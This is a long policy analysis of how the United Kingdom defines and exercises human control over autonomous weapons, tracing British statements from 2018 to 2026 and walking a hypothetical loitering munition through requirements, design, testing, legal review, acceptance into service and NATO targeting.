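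Under the submission, authorised, qualified and experienced people must be involved "at numerous points throughout the system lifecycle", using their judgement to "influence, direct or limit" what the weapon does and its effects. The UK's 2018 description of control mentioned only influencing, which is less demanding than directing or limiting. But the submission joins the three verbs with "or", so influence may still be enough at any given point.

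The type and timing of human involvement depend on factors including the purpose of the mission, the surroundings, the threat, the time available and the risk that the system will not behave as intended. The UK did not rank these factors, and some of them can conflict. For example, a commander may face a fast-moving threat, which is a reason to leave more to the machine, on a crowded street, which is a reason to leave less.

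The UK referred readers to its 2018 and 2020 working papers for its lifecycle approach. The 2020 paper is apparently the expert paper that the UK had once asked people not to read as formal policy.

### Statements in 2025 and 2026

By November 2025, the UK's general statement no longer mentioned the lifecycle. In a working paper for that month's meeting of the treaty's parties, the United Kingdom (2025) regretted that the meeting had dealt only with procedure and praised the expert group's rolling text as the group's best opportunity to fulfil its mandate. It identified the characterisation of the weapons and the application of IHL as key issues. The wording delegations were debating, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", shares the term "context-appropriate" with the British formula but requires more than involvement.

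In February 2026 the government began a review of how it regulates uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence. According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, the armed forces minister, Al Carns, said after a drone industry summit in Riga in late May that there must be a human in the loop. But he said forces also need "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required", because adversaries would not hold back. He said this was consistent with existing policy and that some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

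The Review Conference of November 2026 made one part of the British case harder to defend. In its 2024 submission, the UK had called the CCW's consensus rule "crucial", arguing that any international rules must bind every country likely to develop these weapons. At the conference, the same rule allowed Russia to block a mandate for binding negotiations. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report, names seven countries that led the push for a treaty within a year, including Austria, Belgium and Ireland but not the UK. For now, Britain's control over its own autonomous weapons still depends mostly on British policy, and therefore on its wording.

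### The promise of 2021 and the wording of 2024

The UK's legal position has, if anything, hardened since 2018. That year it called existing law sufficient, in 2020 the campaigners quoted it as saying "more than sufficient", and in 2024 it saw "no gap". It has kept to the view that states should discuss what people do without specifying the technology, but neither the 2022 proposal nor the 2024 submission uses the word "touchpoints".

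The UK's commitment about its own weapons has changed more. In January 2021 the ministry promised that no British weapon would be capable of attacking without human control. In a 2024 submission, the government instead ruled out a category of weapon, writing that the UK does not possess "fully autonomous weapon systems" and has no intention of developing them. It defined these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. The submission also holds that human responsibility for using a weapon can never be removed, so the second part of the definition may describe weapons that could not exist. The first part covers weapons that lack the human involvement the UK considers appropriate, so the government is in effect ruling out weapons it already considers unacceptable.

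The two versions differ on a drone that normally waits for a pilot's approval but can choose its own targets when jamming cuts the radio link. Read in the ordinary way, the 2021 promise bars the UK from having such a drone, because it could attack with nobody in control. The 2024 wording could allow it if a commander had confined it beforehand to a small area and a short time, and the government judged those limits sufficient. Carns therefore had a reasonable case when he called his remarks consistent with current policy, though they are harder to reconcile with the literal wording of the 2021 promise.

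The UK may have changed only how it describes human control. If British missiles were already finding and striking targets in 2021, the ministry must have counted decisions made before launch as human control, and the later wording is just more open about it. The government also made commitments in 2024 that are missing from the earlier letter, such as qualified people at each stage, accountable commanders and meaningful human control as the result, and it asked every other state to renounce fully autonomous weapons too. But to prove that a particular British weapon broke the 2021 promise, a critic only had to show that it could attack without human control. Under the 2024 wording, the critic must also show that the human involvement was wrong for the context, and the government decides what the context requires.

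## What do people decide before a weapon enters service?

By the time a commander receives an autonomous weapon, officials have decided what it is for, engineers have built it, and testers and lawyers have examined it. The UK counts all of this work as human control. For weapons that use artificial intelligence, the current rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive usually called JSP 936, which covers a system's whole life from first idea to disposal. The directive separates what staff "must" do from what they "should" do, but its cover note calls all of it an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

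Suppose the UK wants a loitering munition that searches for armoured vehicles. A soldier launches it towards an area up to 25 kilometres away, where it circles with an infrared camera. Its software, trained on labelled images, gives each vehicle it detects a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the vehicle matches the target profile. If the score reaches a set threshold, the munition dives on the vehicle and explodes. While the radio link works, an operator can call off the dive.

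| Setting | Value in the example | Who fixes it | What a commander can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Shape and heat pattern of armoured vehicles | Requirement writers, then the engineers who choose and label the training images | Nothing |
| Confidence threshold | 0.90 | Engineers, with the ministry's project team | Nothing |
| Maximum flight time | 40 minutes | Requirement writers, then the engineers who choose the battery | Can shorten it |
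| Abort link | Reaches 25 kilometres; if it fails, the munition goes on searching | Requirement writers, then radio and software engineers | Can use it while it works |

### Policy and the requirement

Ministers and senior officials set the policy on what the armed forces may seek. JSP 936 does not list acceptable and unacceptable systems, because the ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does. The ministry accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks it much more likely that a project can succeed by following the rules. British policy therefore excludes few weapons at the outset and relies on the later stages to make them acceptable.

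Capability planners and requirements managers then write down what the weapon has to do. For the munition, they ask for a 40-minute search and for a weapon that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio. A weapon that must attack without a radio link cannot wait for an operator to approve each target, so whoever writes the jamming requirement has ruled out a human in the loop, perhaps without discussing it in those terms.

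Boardman and McNeish, scientists at the ministry's laboratory Dstl, show how a project could write human control into the requirement, in a paper that they stress is not ministry policy. They draw on six dimensions of control used by a NATO research group: freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to use that ability, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. The group turned each dimension into sample requirements, such as that the system must give a trained person "sufficient time" to grasp the situation, decide and act. It put such phrases in brackets for each project to replace with something measurable. For example, if the munition's requirement gives operators at least ten seconds between an alert and the last moment to abort, testers can check whether they get it, whereas they can't measure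 "appropriate" involvement.

The project team must also assess the ethical risk at the outset, and the rating determines who has to approve the project. A project rated critical needs approval from the Ministry of Defence's Second Permanent Secretary, one of its most senior civil servants, or exceptionally from ministers. The command developing the weapon can approve a project rated minor. The ministry bases the level of approval on residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if the planned safeguards work as intended. If the team counts the munition's abort link as a safeguard, the rating falls and a more junior body may approve the weapon, although the requirement is based on the expectation that the enemy will jam the link.

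This stage produces a requirement document, a risk assessment and, for components with major risks, a record of why the team preferred AI to existing technology. It can fail if the requirement is loosely worded. For example, the phrase "armoured vehicles" also covers armoured ambulances, which IHL protects and which are often built on the same hull as troop carriers. If the requirement doesn't mention ambulances, either the engineers will have to decide how the munition treats them or the question will go undecided.

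### Design

Boardman and McNeish think design and development may affect human involvement more than any other stage. In Britain, the supplier's engineers make most of the detailed choices, and a Ministry of Defence project team holds them to the requirement.

In conventional software, engineers can trace a requirement to particular lines of code and back again. JSP 936 acknowledges that machine learning often breaks this link. The munition's software derives its profile of an armoured vehicle from thousands of images that people have collected and labelled, so people define the target largely by choosing images rather than by writing instructions. In place of the missing trace, the ministry requires the team to demonstrate that the training method and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement.

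Suppose the engineers have 20,000 images of troop carriers and 40 of armoured ambulances. Software trained on these images will probably treat an ambulance as a troop carrier, since the two are almost the same shape and a painted red cross may not show up on an infrared camera. For the general problem of rare objects, the ministry's guidance suggests giving them more weight in the data than they have in the world. But if the sensor can't tell the two vehicles apart, more data won't fix the profile, and the project needs another sensor or a limit on where forces may use the weapon.

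Setting the confidence threshold is a different kind of choice. A score of 0.90 is a point on the software's own scale, not a 90 per cent chance that the object is a tank, and engineers learn what it means by counting mistakes. Suppose that at 0.90 the munition recognises 80 of every 100 armoured vehicles and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for a target. At 0.70 it recognises 95 of every 100 but mistakes one civilian vehicle in 25, eight times the error rate at 0.90. Choosing between the two settings resembles a commander's judgement of proportionality, except that an engineer makes it years earlier, for every future attack, without knowing who will be nearby.

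Engineers choose the munition's flight time, which sets the longest period for which a commander may have to predict what will happen in the search area. They also decide whether a munition that loses its link goes on searching, flies to a safe spot and lands, or destroys itself in the air. In this example the munition must work under jamming, so it goes on searching, and the abort link will be missing in some of the conditions where an operator might most want it. Boardman and McNeish accept that control set beforehand may be the only feasible kind when communications fail, but add that designers must then allow for moral, ethical and legal contingencies in advance.

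JSP 936 requires the team to analyse how it has divided functions between people and the machine in every mode of operation, and to make sure people remain in control of the system's effects and accountable for them. The analysis also feeds the legal review. Other records cover where the data came from and the model's known errors and weaknesses. If the weapon wrongly struck an ambulance, these records would let an investigator discover that the training set had contained only 40 ambulances, but they would not have protected the crew.

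### The interface

The interface is the set of screens, controls and alarms an operator uses to monitor the weapon and act on it. It determines how useful an abort link is. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that interfaces give operators two critical means of control: monitoring the system, and overriding or deactivating it. These matter most when other forms of control have failed or when the plan no longer fits events.

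The munition's screen could draw a red box around a vehicle with the word "TANK" and a countdown. Or it could show the infrared picture at full size with the score and the next most likely identification, "lorry, 0.84". The operator would have the same abort button and the same ten seconds with either screen, but only the second would give them much reason to hesitate. The supplier's designers will have chosen the screen with human factors specialists and, if they follow JSP 936, with soldiers who will use the weapon. The ministry requires user involvement but only recommends that the software give measures of uncertainty that people can understand.

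However, Puscas warns that giving operators more information can undermine control, because displays meant to explain an AI system's output can complicate the operator's task. Operators may also trust a system too much or too little, and AI makes both errors more likely. An operator who has watched fifty correct dives may stop looking closely, while one who has seen two false alarms may abort good attacks.

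A poor interface can be worse for the operator than none. Boardman and McNeish discuss "nominal" human control, in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy and has too little time, understanding or power to change the outcome. The design file would still record an operator with an abort button, but that person may become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure they could not have prevented.

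### Testing and evaluation

JSP 936 divides the data for a learning system into three sets. Engineers train the model on one set and use another to judge when it has learned enough. A separate team then verifies its performance on the third, which the developers should not have used. Trials units also fire the finished weapon on ranges. The team must show that the system works across its operational design domain, meaning the conditions engineers designed it for, including the limits of those conditions and realistic unusual cases.

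The results must meet performance targets, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. The UK's 2022 outline for a manual asked what failure rate is acceptable. JSP 936 gives no figure, but suggests that a system replacing an existing method might only need to perform as well as that method. How hard this is for the munition depends largely on which existing method the team chooses for the comparison. It would be easy to match an artillery barrage, but might be very hard to match a drone pilot who studies each vehicle on a screen.

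If testers present the munition with 300 civilian vehicles, on a range and with a dummy warhead, and it dives on none of them, the true error rate may still be above zero. If the munition mistook one civilian vehicle in 100 for a target, the chance of 300 trials without a mistake would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. By the usual statistical standard, the testers can say that the rate is probably below one in 100, but not that it is as low as one in 10,000.

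Even this conclusion holds only for conditions like those of the trials. If the testers used four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, day and night, and three states of vehicle (moving, parked and partly hidden), there would be 72 combinations, with about four trials of each. A munition that misidentified half the partly hidden vehicles in woodland on foggy nights would still pass all four trials of that combination about 6 per cent of the time. A good average result can therefore hide frequent errors in one combination of conditions, and a commander might use the weapon in those conditions.

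The trial statistics support no conclusion about conditions outside the trials. Engineers often use theory to extend test results, for example to calculate how a wing will behave at a speed nobody has flown, but learned software rarely comes with such a theory. The ministry notes that AI can respond to different features of the data than a person would. If most of the tanks in the training images had hot engines and most of the lorries were cold, the software may have learned to identify tanks by their heat. It would then pass every trial that preserved this pattern, but mistake lorries with running engines for tanks.

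The Ministry of Defence does not expect any AI to be reliable outside its design domain, and does not guarantee that it will be free of error inside that domain. It also doubts that engineers can identify every input that falls outside. Even so, it requires teams to show that a system behaves safely when it receives such inputs. Testers can do this only for problems they anticipate, such as snow or a broken camera, so no team can fully meet the requirement. It is still useful because it makes teams decide what the munition should do when an image looks unfamiliar.

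The ministry considers testing critically important because, even when a system's behaviour is unexplained, "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems". Buchan (2026) objects in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that even if a system has an excellent record of telling combatants from civilians, its compliance may be "more luck than judgement" without a sound technical explanation. The ministry's argument is more convincing for conditions that closely match the trials, because a large enough sample of results is good evidence even if nobody can explain them. Buchan's objection is stronger when a commander wants to use the system in other conditions, since an explanation of why the software works would be the main reason to expect it to keep working.

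An enemy will also try to create conditions that the testers did not foresee. Buchan describes attacks that alter an object's appearance, such as changing a school bus so that software classifies it as a military transport. JSP 936 requires teams to analyse such threats, though they can only test against attacks they know about.

Boardman and McNeish argue that testing should also cover the people who use the weapon. Most trials check the machine against its specification. Testers could also deliberately send the munition towards the wrong vehicles and count how often operators abort in time, to find out whether the ten seconds in the requirement are enough.

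It is doubtful that the ministry has the expertise for all this. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, cites a 2025 parliamentary inquiry that found a shortage of AI staff and little use of AI expertise in decisions about what to buy. The ministry has launched an AI Model Arena, which tests models in realistic missions and under hostile conditions, but the brief describes it as a pilot without permanent funding.

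### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds them. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, means or method, so it begins before a weapon exists. It also extends beyond IHL to other law, such as human rights law.

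In Britain, serving military lawyers carry out the legal reviews of weapons. They work at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre in Shrivenham, a ministry think tank outside the command of the navy, army and air force. The Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016), still the main public account of the process, sets out three points at which they advise: when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits fully to buying a particular weapon, and when the finished weapon enters service. One lawyer follows the project throughout, and a second must sign the advice. Weapons needed urgently on the battlefield can have an oral review, with fuller written advice to follow.

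Besides munitions, the lawyers must review sights, data links and software that processes target data, so they would review the munition's software even if the ministry bought it separately from the airframe. If the UK bought the whole weapon from an ally that had already reviewed it, British lawyers would still do their own review, because states have different obligations and interpret shared ones differently. When the lawyers conclude that equipment such as a new radio needs no review, they record that decision.

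The phrase "in some or all circumstances" covers two kinds of weapon. Some are unlawful however anyone uses them, and reviewers should reject these. The ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* gives poison as an example. Many others are unlawful only under certain conditions, and reviewers should attach limits to their use. Buchan gives the example of an armed robotic vehicle that distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which it performs well.

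A reviewer who applied the same reasoning to the munition might approve it for open country with no civilian traffic and forbid its use in snow, where it had been tested little. The review could not establish that a particular attack would be proportionate, because that depends on who is near the target at the time. Buchan leaves that judgement to commanders and asks the reviewer only whether the weapon makes it harder for them to comply with the proportionality rule. Reviewers also assess a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. If the ministry describes the munition as a weapon for open country, a commander may learn very little from the review about using it in a town.

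Evidence is especially important for a learning system. British lawyers ask for all the relevant documents as soon as they exist, including trial reports, live firing results and computer models, and list them in footnotes to their advice. According to Buchan, the lawyers must understand how developers trained the system and what the test results mean, though they need not be technical experts. For the munition, the reviewer would want to know at least where the images came from, which vehicles were rare or missing, how often the software made mistakes in each condition, whether it keeps learning after delivery, and how easily an enemy could fool it. Buchan puts the burden on the technical experts to show that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to restrict the system to defence, stable surroundings or use under constant human control, or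 reject it.

The lawyers depend on the project for most of these facts. They send each draft to the procurement team, which checks that they have understood the technology. That team knows the weapon best, but it also wants to buy it. Staff turnover is another weakness. The lawyers normally serve for three years, while the average time to award a large defence contract was until recently 6.5 years, according to CSIS, so the lawyer who starts a review will probably have moved on before the weapon arrives.

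Baroness Goldie, then a defence minister, told Parliament that the assessment feeds into usage instructions and authorities for each system (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022). Soldiers receive the lawyers' conclusions through those instructions. The reviews contain classified material, and SIPRI (2015) pointed out that no international body oversees them. One British failure became public when the defence minister Nick Harvey apologised for referring to a legal review of certain depleted uranium munitions. The campaign group Article 36 reported that the review had never taken place, and Harvey said he had made the error in good faith.

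*Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), by the campaign group Article 36, argued that legal reviews apply existing law, which contains no explicit duty to keep human control. This objection to relying on reviews would remain even if every review were thorough. Article 36 proposed creating such a duty, with legal reviews as one way to enforce it. Reviewers would ask which objects other than the intended targets might match the target profile, whether a commander can limit the area and time enough to assess each likely use of force, what the weapon reports back, and whether anyone can change its instructions or switch it off. The answers would affect one another, so a weapon with a broad target profile would need a smaller area and a shorter flight.

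The munition could get quite different results under the two approaches. It passes a conventional review if its use would be lawful in some circumstances, such as in a desert empty except for enemy tanks. The campaign group's questions concern what a commander will know and be able to change, wherever the weapon goes. A munition that keeps searching for 40 minutes after losing its link would do badly on several of them. However, the group did not say how much control is sufficient, so two reviewers could use its questions and reach different verdicts.

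### When a change needs a new review

The Ministry of Defence promises a further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. Buchan reads the treaty as requiring one only after a material change, judged case by case. Others, including Australia's defence department, favour reviewing autonomous weapons throughout their life cycle.

Buchan's example of a change that needs no new review is a drone made smaller and lighter to save fuel. The example fits a loitering munition badly. If a lighter battery lengthens the flight from 40 minutes to 60, the target profile and warhead stay the same, but commanders must predict what will happen in the search area for 20 more minutes. The extra endurance is a change in capability, so the British rule would presumably require a new review.

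Software updates are harder to judge, because one that teaches the munition to recognise a new type of tank may also change how it classifies tractors. JSP 936 therefore requires teams to retest old behaviour as well as new, in case the update has broken something that worked. The campaign group Article 36 adds that a system can become new without any change to its parts, as when an armed drone that people used to control begins to take its targets from a separate computer. If the munition learned from each flight, it would change too often for reviewers to approve each version. They would have to approve limits on how it may change, or the ministry could forbid it to learn in service.

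### Acceptance into service

When the munition passes from its developers to a front-line command, a senior officer in that command must understand and accept the risk of using it. JSP 936 calls this person the Responsible AI Senior Officer. The developers' senior officer must first make sure that the command has arranged who will be accountable for the weapon. Somebody must also state where people are involved and who is accountable in each agreed context of use. This statement amounts to the UK's lifecycle argument applied to a single weapon. A team must review the statement if the context changes.

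These officers must rely on evidence that other people have produced, because they do not test or certify anything themselves. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on their first year, describes their role as "strategic and facilitative" and the ministry's implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage", with gaps in skills and data management. Each organisation makes an annual statement of assurance backed by evidence that others can audit. The public can see a summary of these statements but not Part 2 of JSP 936, which contains the ethical risk assessment toolkit, according to the AI Knowledge Tree, a discussion aid produced with Dstl.

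Time pressure could weaken this stage. In April 2026 the ministry opened a three-month fast-track process for buying software and AI. According to the CSIS brief, the speed is welcome, but a system that tested well can fail six months into service as its surroundings or the enemy's tactics change. JSP 936 therefore requires monitoring in service, but the ministry has not yet turned this requirement into concrete contract terms, according to the brief. A supplier might therefore deliver a munition that passes every test but have no obligation to retrain it when the enemy changes its camouflage.

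The limits that testers and lawyers have set must also still apply after the handover. Suppose the lawyers reviewing the munition forbid its use in snow. The ministry can print this rule in the operating instructions, or it can have the engineers program the munition not to launch when its camera detects snow. A commander under attack can ignore the printed rule. That is dangerous if the software does confuse lorries with tanks in snow, but it may save a unit if the lawyers were too cautious. The commander cannot override the programmed limit, even when the camera has mistaken pale sand for snow.

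## What do commanders and operators decide once a weapon is in service?

Once a command has accepted a weapon into service, its officers decide whether to use it, against what, and within which limits. NATO forces make these decisions through a six-phase targeting cycle when they have time to plan an attack. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes the cycle, drawing on the alliance's 2016 doctrine and on conversations with more than fifty practitioners, including intelligence officers, legal advisers and commanders. Ekelhof wanted the Geneva debate on autonomous weapons to consider the whole cycle, because people settle most of the important questions about a planned attack before anyone releases a weapon.

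### The six phases

Before the cycle starts, the North Atlantic Council decides that the alliance will intervene and sets the political aims, any restrictions, and broad sets of permitted targets, such as air defences or military stores. Every NATO government, including the UK's, has a seat on the Council.

In phase 1, the joint force commander turns those aims into military objectives and tasks. This affects the legality of every later attack, since nobody can weigh civilian harm against military advantage without knowing what the force is trying to achieve. Ekelhof quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that staff who lose sight of the objectives can slip into "blind target servicing".

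In phase 2, staff develop the targets. Analysts study how an enemy system works and where it is vulnerable, which can take months. To disable an oil refinery, for example, they need someone who knows refineries, because a strike on the wrong part could start a fire that endangers the population and permanently ruins the plant. Other staff check the intelligence and ask whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement, and whether it would endanger civilians or cause political trouble. They also ask what would happen if they left the target alone. Finally, a board that includes legal and political advisers presents the targets to the commander, who approves, rejects or suspends each one.

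In phase 3, specialists work out which weapon would produce the desired effect and how many the force needs. They also estimate the damage to civilians and their property, and the commander uses this estimate to judge proportionality. In phase 4, the commander gives final approval and assigns each target to part of the force, with any restrictions.

In phase 5, the first in which anyone uses a weapon, the unit repeats much of this work in more detail and takes its own precautions. It then carries out the strike in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In phase 6, staff judge whether the attack worked and was lawful, and their findings inform the next round of phase 1. After an air strike, they may need people on the ground because civilian harm is not always visible from above.

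Ekelhof suggests that intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. In a planned operation, people do most of the target selection in phase 2, although delegates in Geneva usually discuss it as something a weapon does in phase 5. This human role in phase 2 supports the UK's claim that people control force at many points besides the moment of engagement. It gives less support to the lifecycle account's claims about design, because officers in phases 2 to 4 are thinking about a particular refinery or bunker, whereas an engineer who sets a confidence threshold has no particular target in mind.

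The cycle also describes only some attacks. Ekelhof leaves out self-defence, because crews under attack have no time for such a process. That excludes the guns and missile batteries that fire automatically at incoming missiles. People decide what these weapons may hit mainly when they design them and when they switch on the automatic mode.

### Planned and unexpected targets

Ekelhof's 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, *Operationalizing meaningful human control*, explains how deliberate targeting differs from dynamic targeting. In deliberate targeting, staff identify a target early enough to take it through the whole cycle and schedule the strike. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear unexpectedly, or that planners knew about but had not located in time. Staff follow largely the same steps under the same law and rules of engagement, but much faster, because they cannot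 wait for the next board meeting if, for example, a missile launcher leaves its shelter for twenty minutes.

This speed affects how much the pilot knows. Before a deliberate mission, the pilot receives a package with a description of the target, its coordinates, the estimate of civilian damage, the recommended weapons, the aim points and the weather forecast. Before a dynamic mission, the pilot may learn only which area to patrol and when. Once a target appears, the pilot gets only the information needed for an effective attack, and may not know what kind of target it is or why the force wants to hit it.

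### A crewed F-16 at night

Ekelhof uses a routine deliberate mission to examine the common assumption that a pilot in a cockpit has meaningful control over the aircraft's bombs. In this mission, a crewed F-16 attacks a military compound through thick cloud and heavy rain. It carries JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves to a set of GPS coordinates.

The pilot carries out the six steps of phase 5 as follows:

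1. **Find.** The pilot flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound.
2. **Fix.** This step normally confirms the target's identity, but the pilot cannot see the compound and relies on the aircraft's systems and on the staff who validated the target.
3. **Track.** The compound does not move, so there is little to do.
4. **Target.** Intelligence staff, lawyers and the commander have already dealt with the legal questions. The pilot only has to load the coordinates and the course, angle and speed of impact. Because the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may not even need to ask permission to strike.
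5. **Engage.** A computer indicates the best moment for release, and the pilot presses the switch. The bomb then follows satellite signals to the coordinates.
6. **Assess.** The pilot may be able to report only that the bomb hit, without knowing what it destroyed.

The pilot does not gather intelligence about the compound or analyse the law at any point. This comes close to the button-pressing that Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, refused to count as human control. Ekelhof accepts that pressing the switch is hardly an informed judgement about the target, but also argues that a properly briefed pilot does expect a particular effect on a known target. Ekelhof thinks it more useful to ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions, and calls this arrangement "distributed control".

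The case is good evidence against judging control only by what the operator does, because a rule that every pilot must personally assess the target would forbid many routine strikes. But the bad weather and the choice of bomb make the pilot's role unusually small. In clear weather with a laser-guided bomb, a pilot who had to find the compound by sight might notice a bus outside it. The case also depends on the planners' information still being correct. If a family took shelter in the compound after the last intelligence report, the pilot could not see them, and someone else would have to notice and stop the strike.

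The pilot decides very little, but other people have chosen this compound and approved an attack on it, and the bomb cannot search for a different target. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, may hit an object that nobody in the chain of command has specifically considered.

### Limits on an autonomous weapon in use

*Target profiles* (2020), by the campaign group Article 36, contrasts autonomous weapons with weapons for which the commander specifies where and when force will occur. An autonomous weapon applies force to anything that matches its target profile, and the commander can only limit where and when that may happen.

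The loitering munition that searches for armoured vehicles is a weapon of this kind. The commander can't change its target profile or confidence threshold, but can still decide whether to launch it, how large an area it searches, how much of its 40-minute flight it uses, how many munitions to send, and whether an operator watches.

The same weapon, with the same test results and legal review, can be much more likely to attack a civilian vehicle when it searches a larger area. Suppose there is one civilian vehicle per square kilometre, no armoured vehicle in the area, and the munition mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for a target. If it inspects *n* vehicles and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it attacks at least one is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. In a circle with a radius of 2 kilometres, which covers about 13 square kilometres, it inspects about 13 vehicles and has about a 6 per cent chance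 of attacking at least one. With a radius of 5 kilometres, it inspects about 79 vehicles, and the chance is about 33 per cent.

A longer search is riskier, partly because more civilian vehicles can enter the area. If one enters every minute, a 40-minute search gives the munition 30 more opportunities for a mistake than a 10-minute search. The commander's information also gets older, and a crew may surrender or an ambulance may arrive during the search.

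Limits on the number of engagements determine how much a weapon can do before a person reconsiders. The munition has one warhead, so each launch can cause only one explosion. A commander who launches ten at once, or leaves a gun in automatic mode until it runs out of ammunition, authorises many strikes with one decision.

An operator who can call off a dive gives the commander some protection against errors in these earlier decisions. The ICRC (2019) told the expert group that an operator supervising a system this way needs awareness of the situation, enough time to step in, and a means of doing so, such as a radio link. Boardman and McNeish write that live supervision might not be feasible if an enemy jams the link, an attack comes too fast, there are more weapons than people can watch, or the information is too complex for anyone to follow. Commanders can then still restrict the weapon's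 time, area and behaviour, and decide in advance what should make it abort.

### The SIPRI and Red Cross scheme

The joint SIPRI and ICRC report *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sorts these measures into three kinds. The last column of the table applies them to the munition.

| Kind of control | Measures in the scheme | What the commander might do |
|---|---|---|
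| Limits on the weapon | Restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the weapon's effects; build in fail-safe mechanisms | Set a 2-kilometre search radius and a 10-minute flight |
| Limits on the environment | Use the weapon where there are no civilians, or keep them out with exclusion zones, barriers and warnings | Close the road, or wait until a patrol reports that the area is empty |
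| Human supervision | Watch the weapon and be able to veto its choice, override it or switch it off | Assign a trained operator and keep the munition within radio range |

Under the scheme, any combination of these measures must meet two requirements. Users must be reasonably certain what effects the weapon will have where they use it, and they must exercise judgement and intent in each attack.

At a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, participants tested different combinations in fictional but realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. Boulanin and colleagues concluded that no single combination suits every situation, but that most situations need all three kinds of control. When one kind is weak, the others have to be stronger. For example, a ship's crew facing many missiles cannot supervise each engagement properly, so the defence gun needs a narrower target profile and tighter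 control over its surroundings. The munition goes on searching when it loses contact, so if the enemy is likely to jam its link, a commander would have to assume that nobody can stop it and choose the area and duration accordingly.

The scheme is stricter about weapons that attack people. The law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, although they may look much the same to a sensor as they did before. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that limits on the weapon and its environment can solve this problem, and think that such weapons probably always need human supervision or direct remote control. Weapons that attack only equipment might operate unsupervised in a few narrow circumstances.

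Boulanin and colleagues also object that the Geneva talks tend to treat the stages of the lifecycle as equally important. They start from a specific attack, ask what the weapon's users must be able to know and do, and work back to what designers have to provide. In their view, human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace controls at the point of use. The UK's sunrise diagram does not rank the stages by importance.

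Control can also be spread too thinly among the people using a weapon. One person may supervise its navigation while another supervises its targeting, and Boulanin and colleagues warn that such arrangements should reinforce control rather than dilute it. Two supervisors may be worse than one if each assumes the other is watching for problems.

The scheme comes from legal analysis and expert discussion, not weapons trials. It gives commanders a good list of things to limit, but no way to judge whether a particular limit, such as 2 kilometres, is small enough.

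### The order in which a commander decides

Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, looked for common ground in statements that governments, organisations and scholars made between 2013 and 2021. The resulting framework has five elements and centres on the person who decides to deploy the weapon:

1. **Awareness** of the weapon, its surroundings and how the two will interact.
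2. **Weaponeering**, which here means deciding whether to use this weapon at all.
3. **Context control**, meaning limits on the weapon's settings, area, time and surroundings, and possibly a live link to an operator.
4. **Predictability** of what the weapon will do.
5. **Accountability** for the result.

Each element depends on earlier ones. Commanders need awareness to choose a weapon and set its limits, and good limits make its behaviour easier to predict. A commander who understood the weapon, chose it and set its limits cannot easily blame the machine for a foreseeable result. Tighter limits can make up for poor understanding. For example, a commander who doesn't know how the munition's software tells a tank from a tractor could confine the munition to an area with no tractors.

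Kwik regards the decision not to use a weapon as the strongest form of control. A commander can make that decision even when the weapon's design leaves few settings to change, though it is dangerous for a unit with no other way of stopping an attack.

The sources Kwik compared disagree about the live link. Some insist that people must take part in decisions in real time, while others deny that the law strictly requires this. The campaign group Article 36 left the question open in 2017. If the enemy is jamming the munition's radio, the first view rules out the launch, but the second could allow it over a small area that the commander knows to be empty of civilians. Kwik includes the link in the framework but notes that its inclusion is contested.

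Kwik gave every statement equal weight, whoever made it, so the framework is a good guide to what people in the debate want from commanders. Their agreement does not show that the five elements are enough to make an attack lawful.

### What the UK has said about these limits

The UK has accepted most of these limits as ways to exercise control. In *From "pink eyed terminators" to a clear-eyed response*, written for the campaign group Article 36, Moyes (2020) reviewed the UK's contributions in Geneva and approved of much in them. According to Moyes, the UK had said that people can exert control by restricting a system's target profiles, where and for how long it operates, and how many times it may apply force. It had also said that design and training should make a system understandable to its operators, and that different situations call for different limits.

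Moyes thought that this largely matched the campaign group's own view. He mainly complained that the useful material was scattered across many statements, and that the UK always presented it alongside the claim that existing law was sufficient. He wrote that the UK could argue that the law requires a commander to define the area and duration of an attack, but that other states might not agree. He took such disagreements as evidence that existing law is inadequate, and urged the UK to set out its approach in one place. In its November 2020 letter to the Defence Secretary, which Article 36 published, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots still praised the "valuable content" of British contributions on human control.

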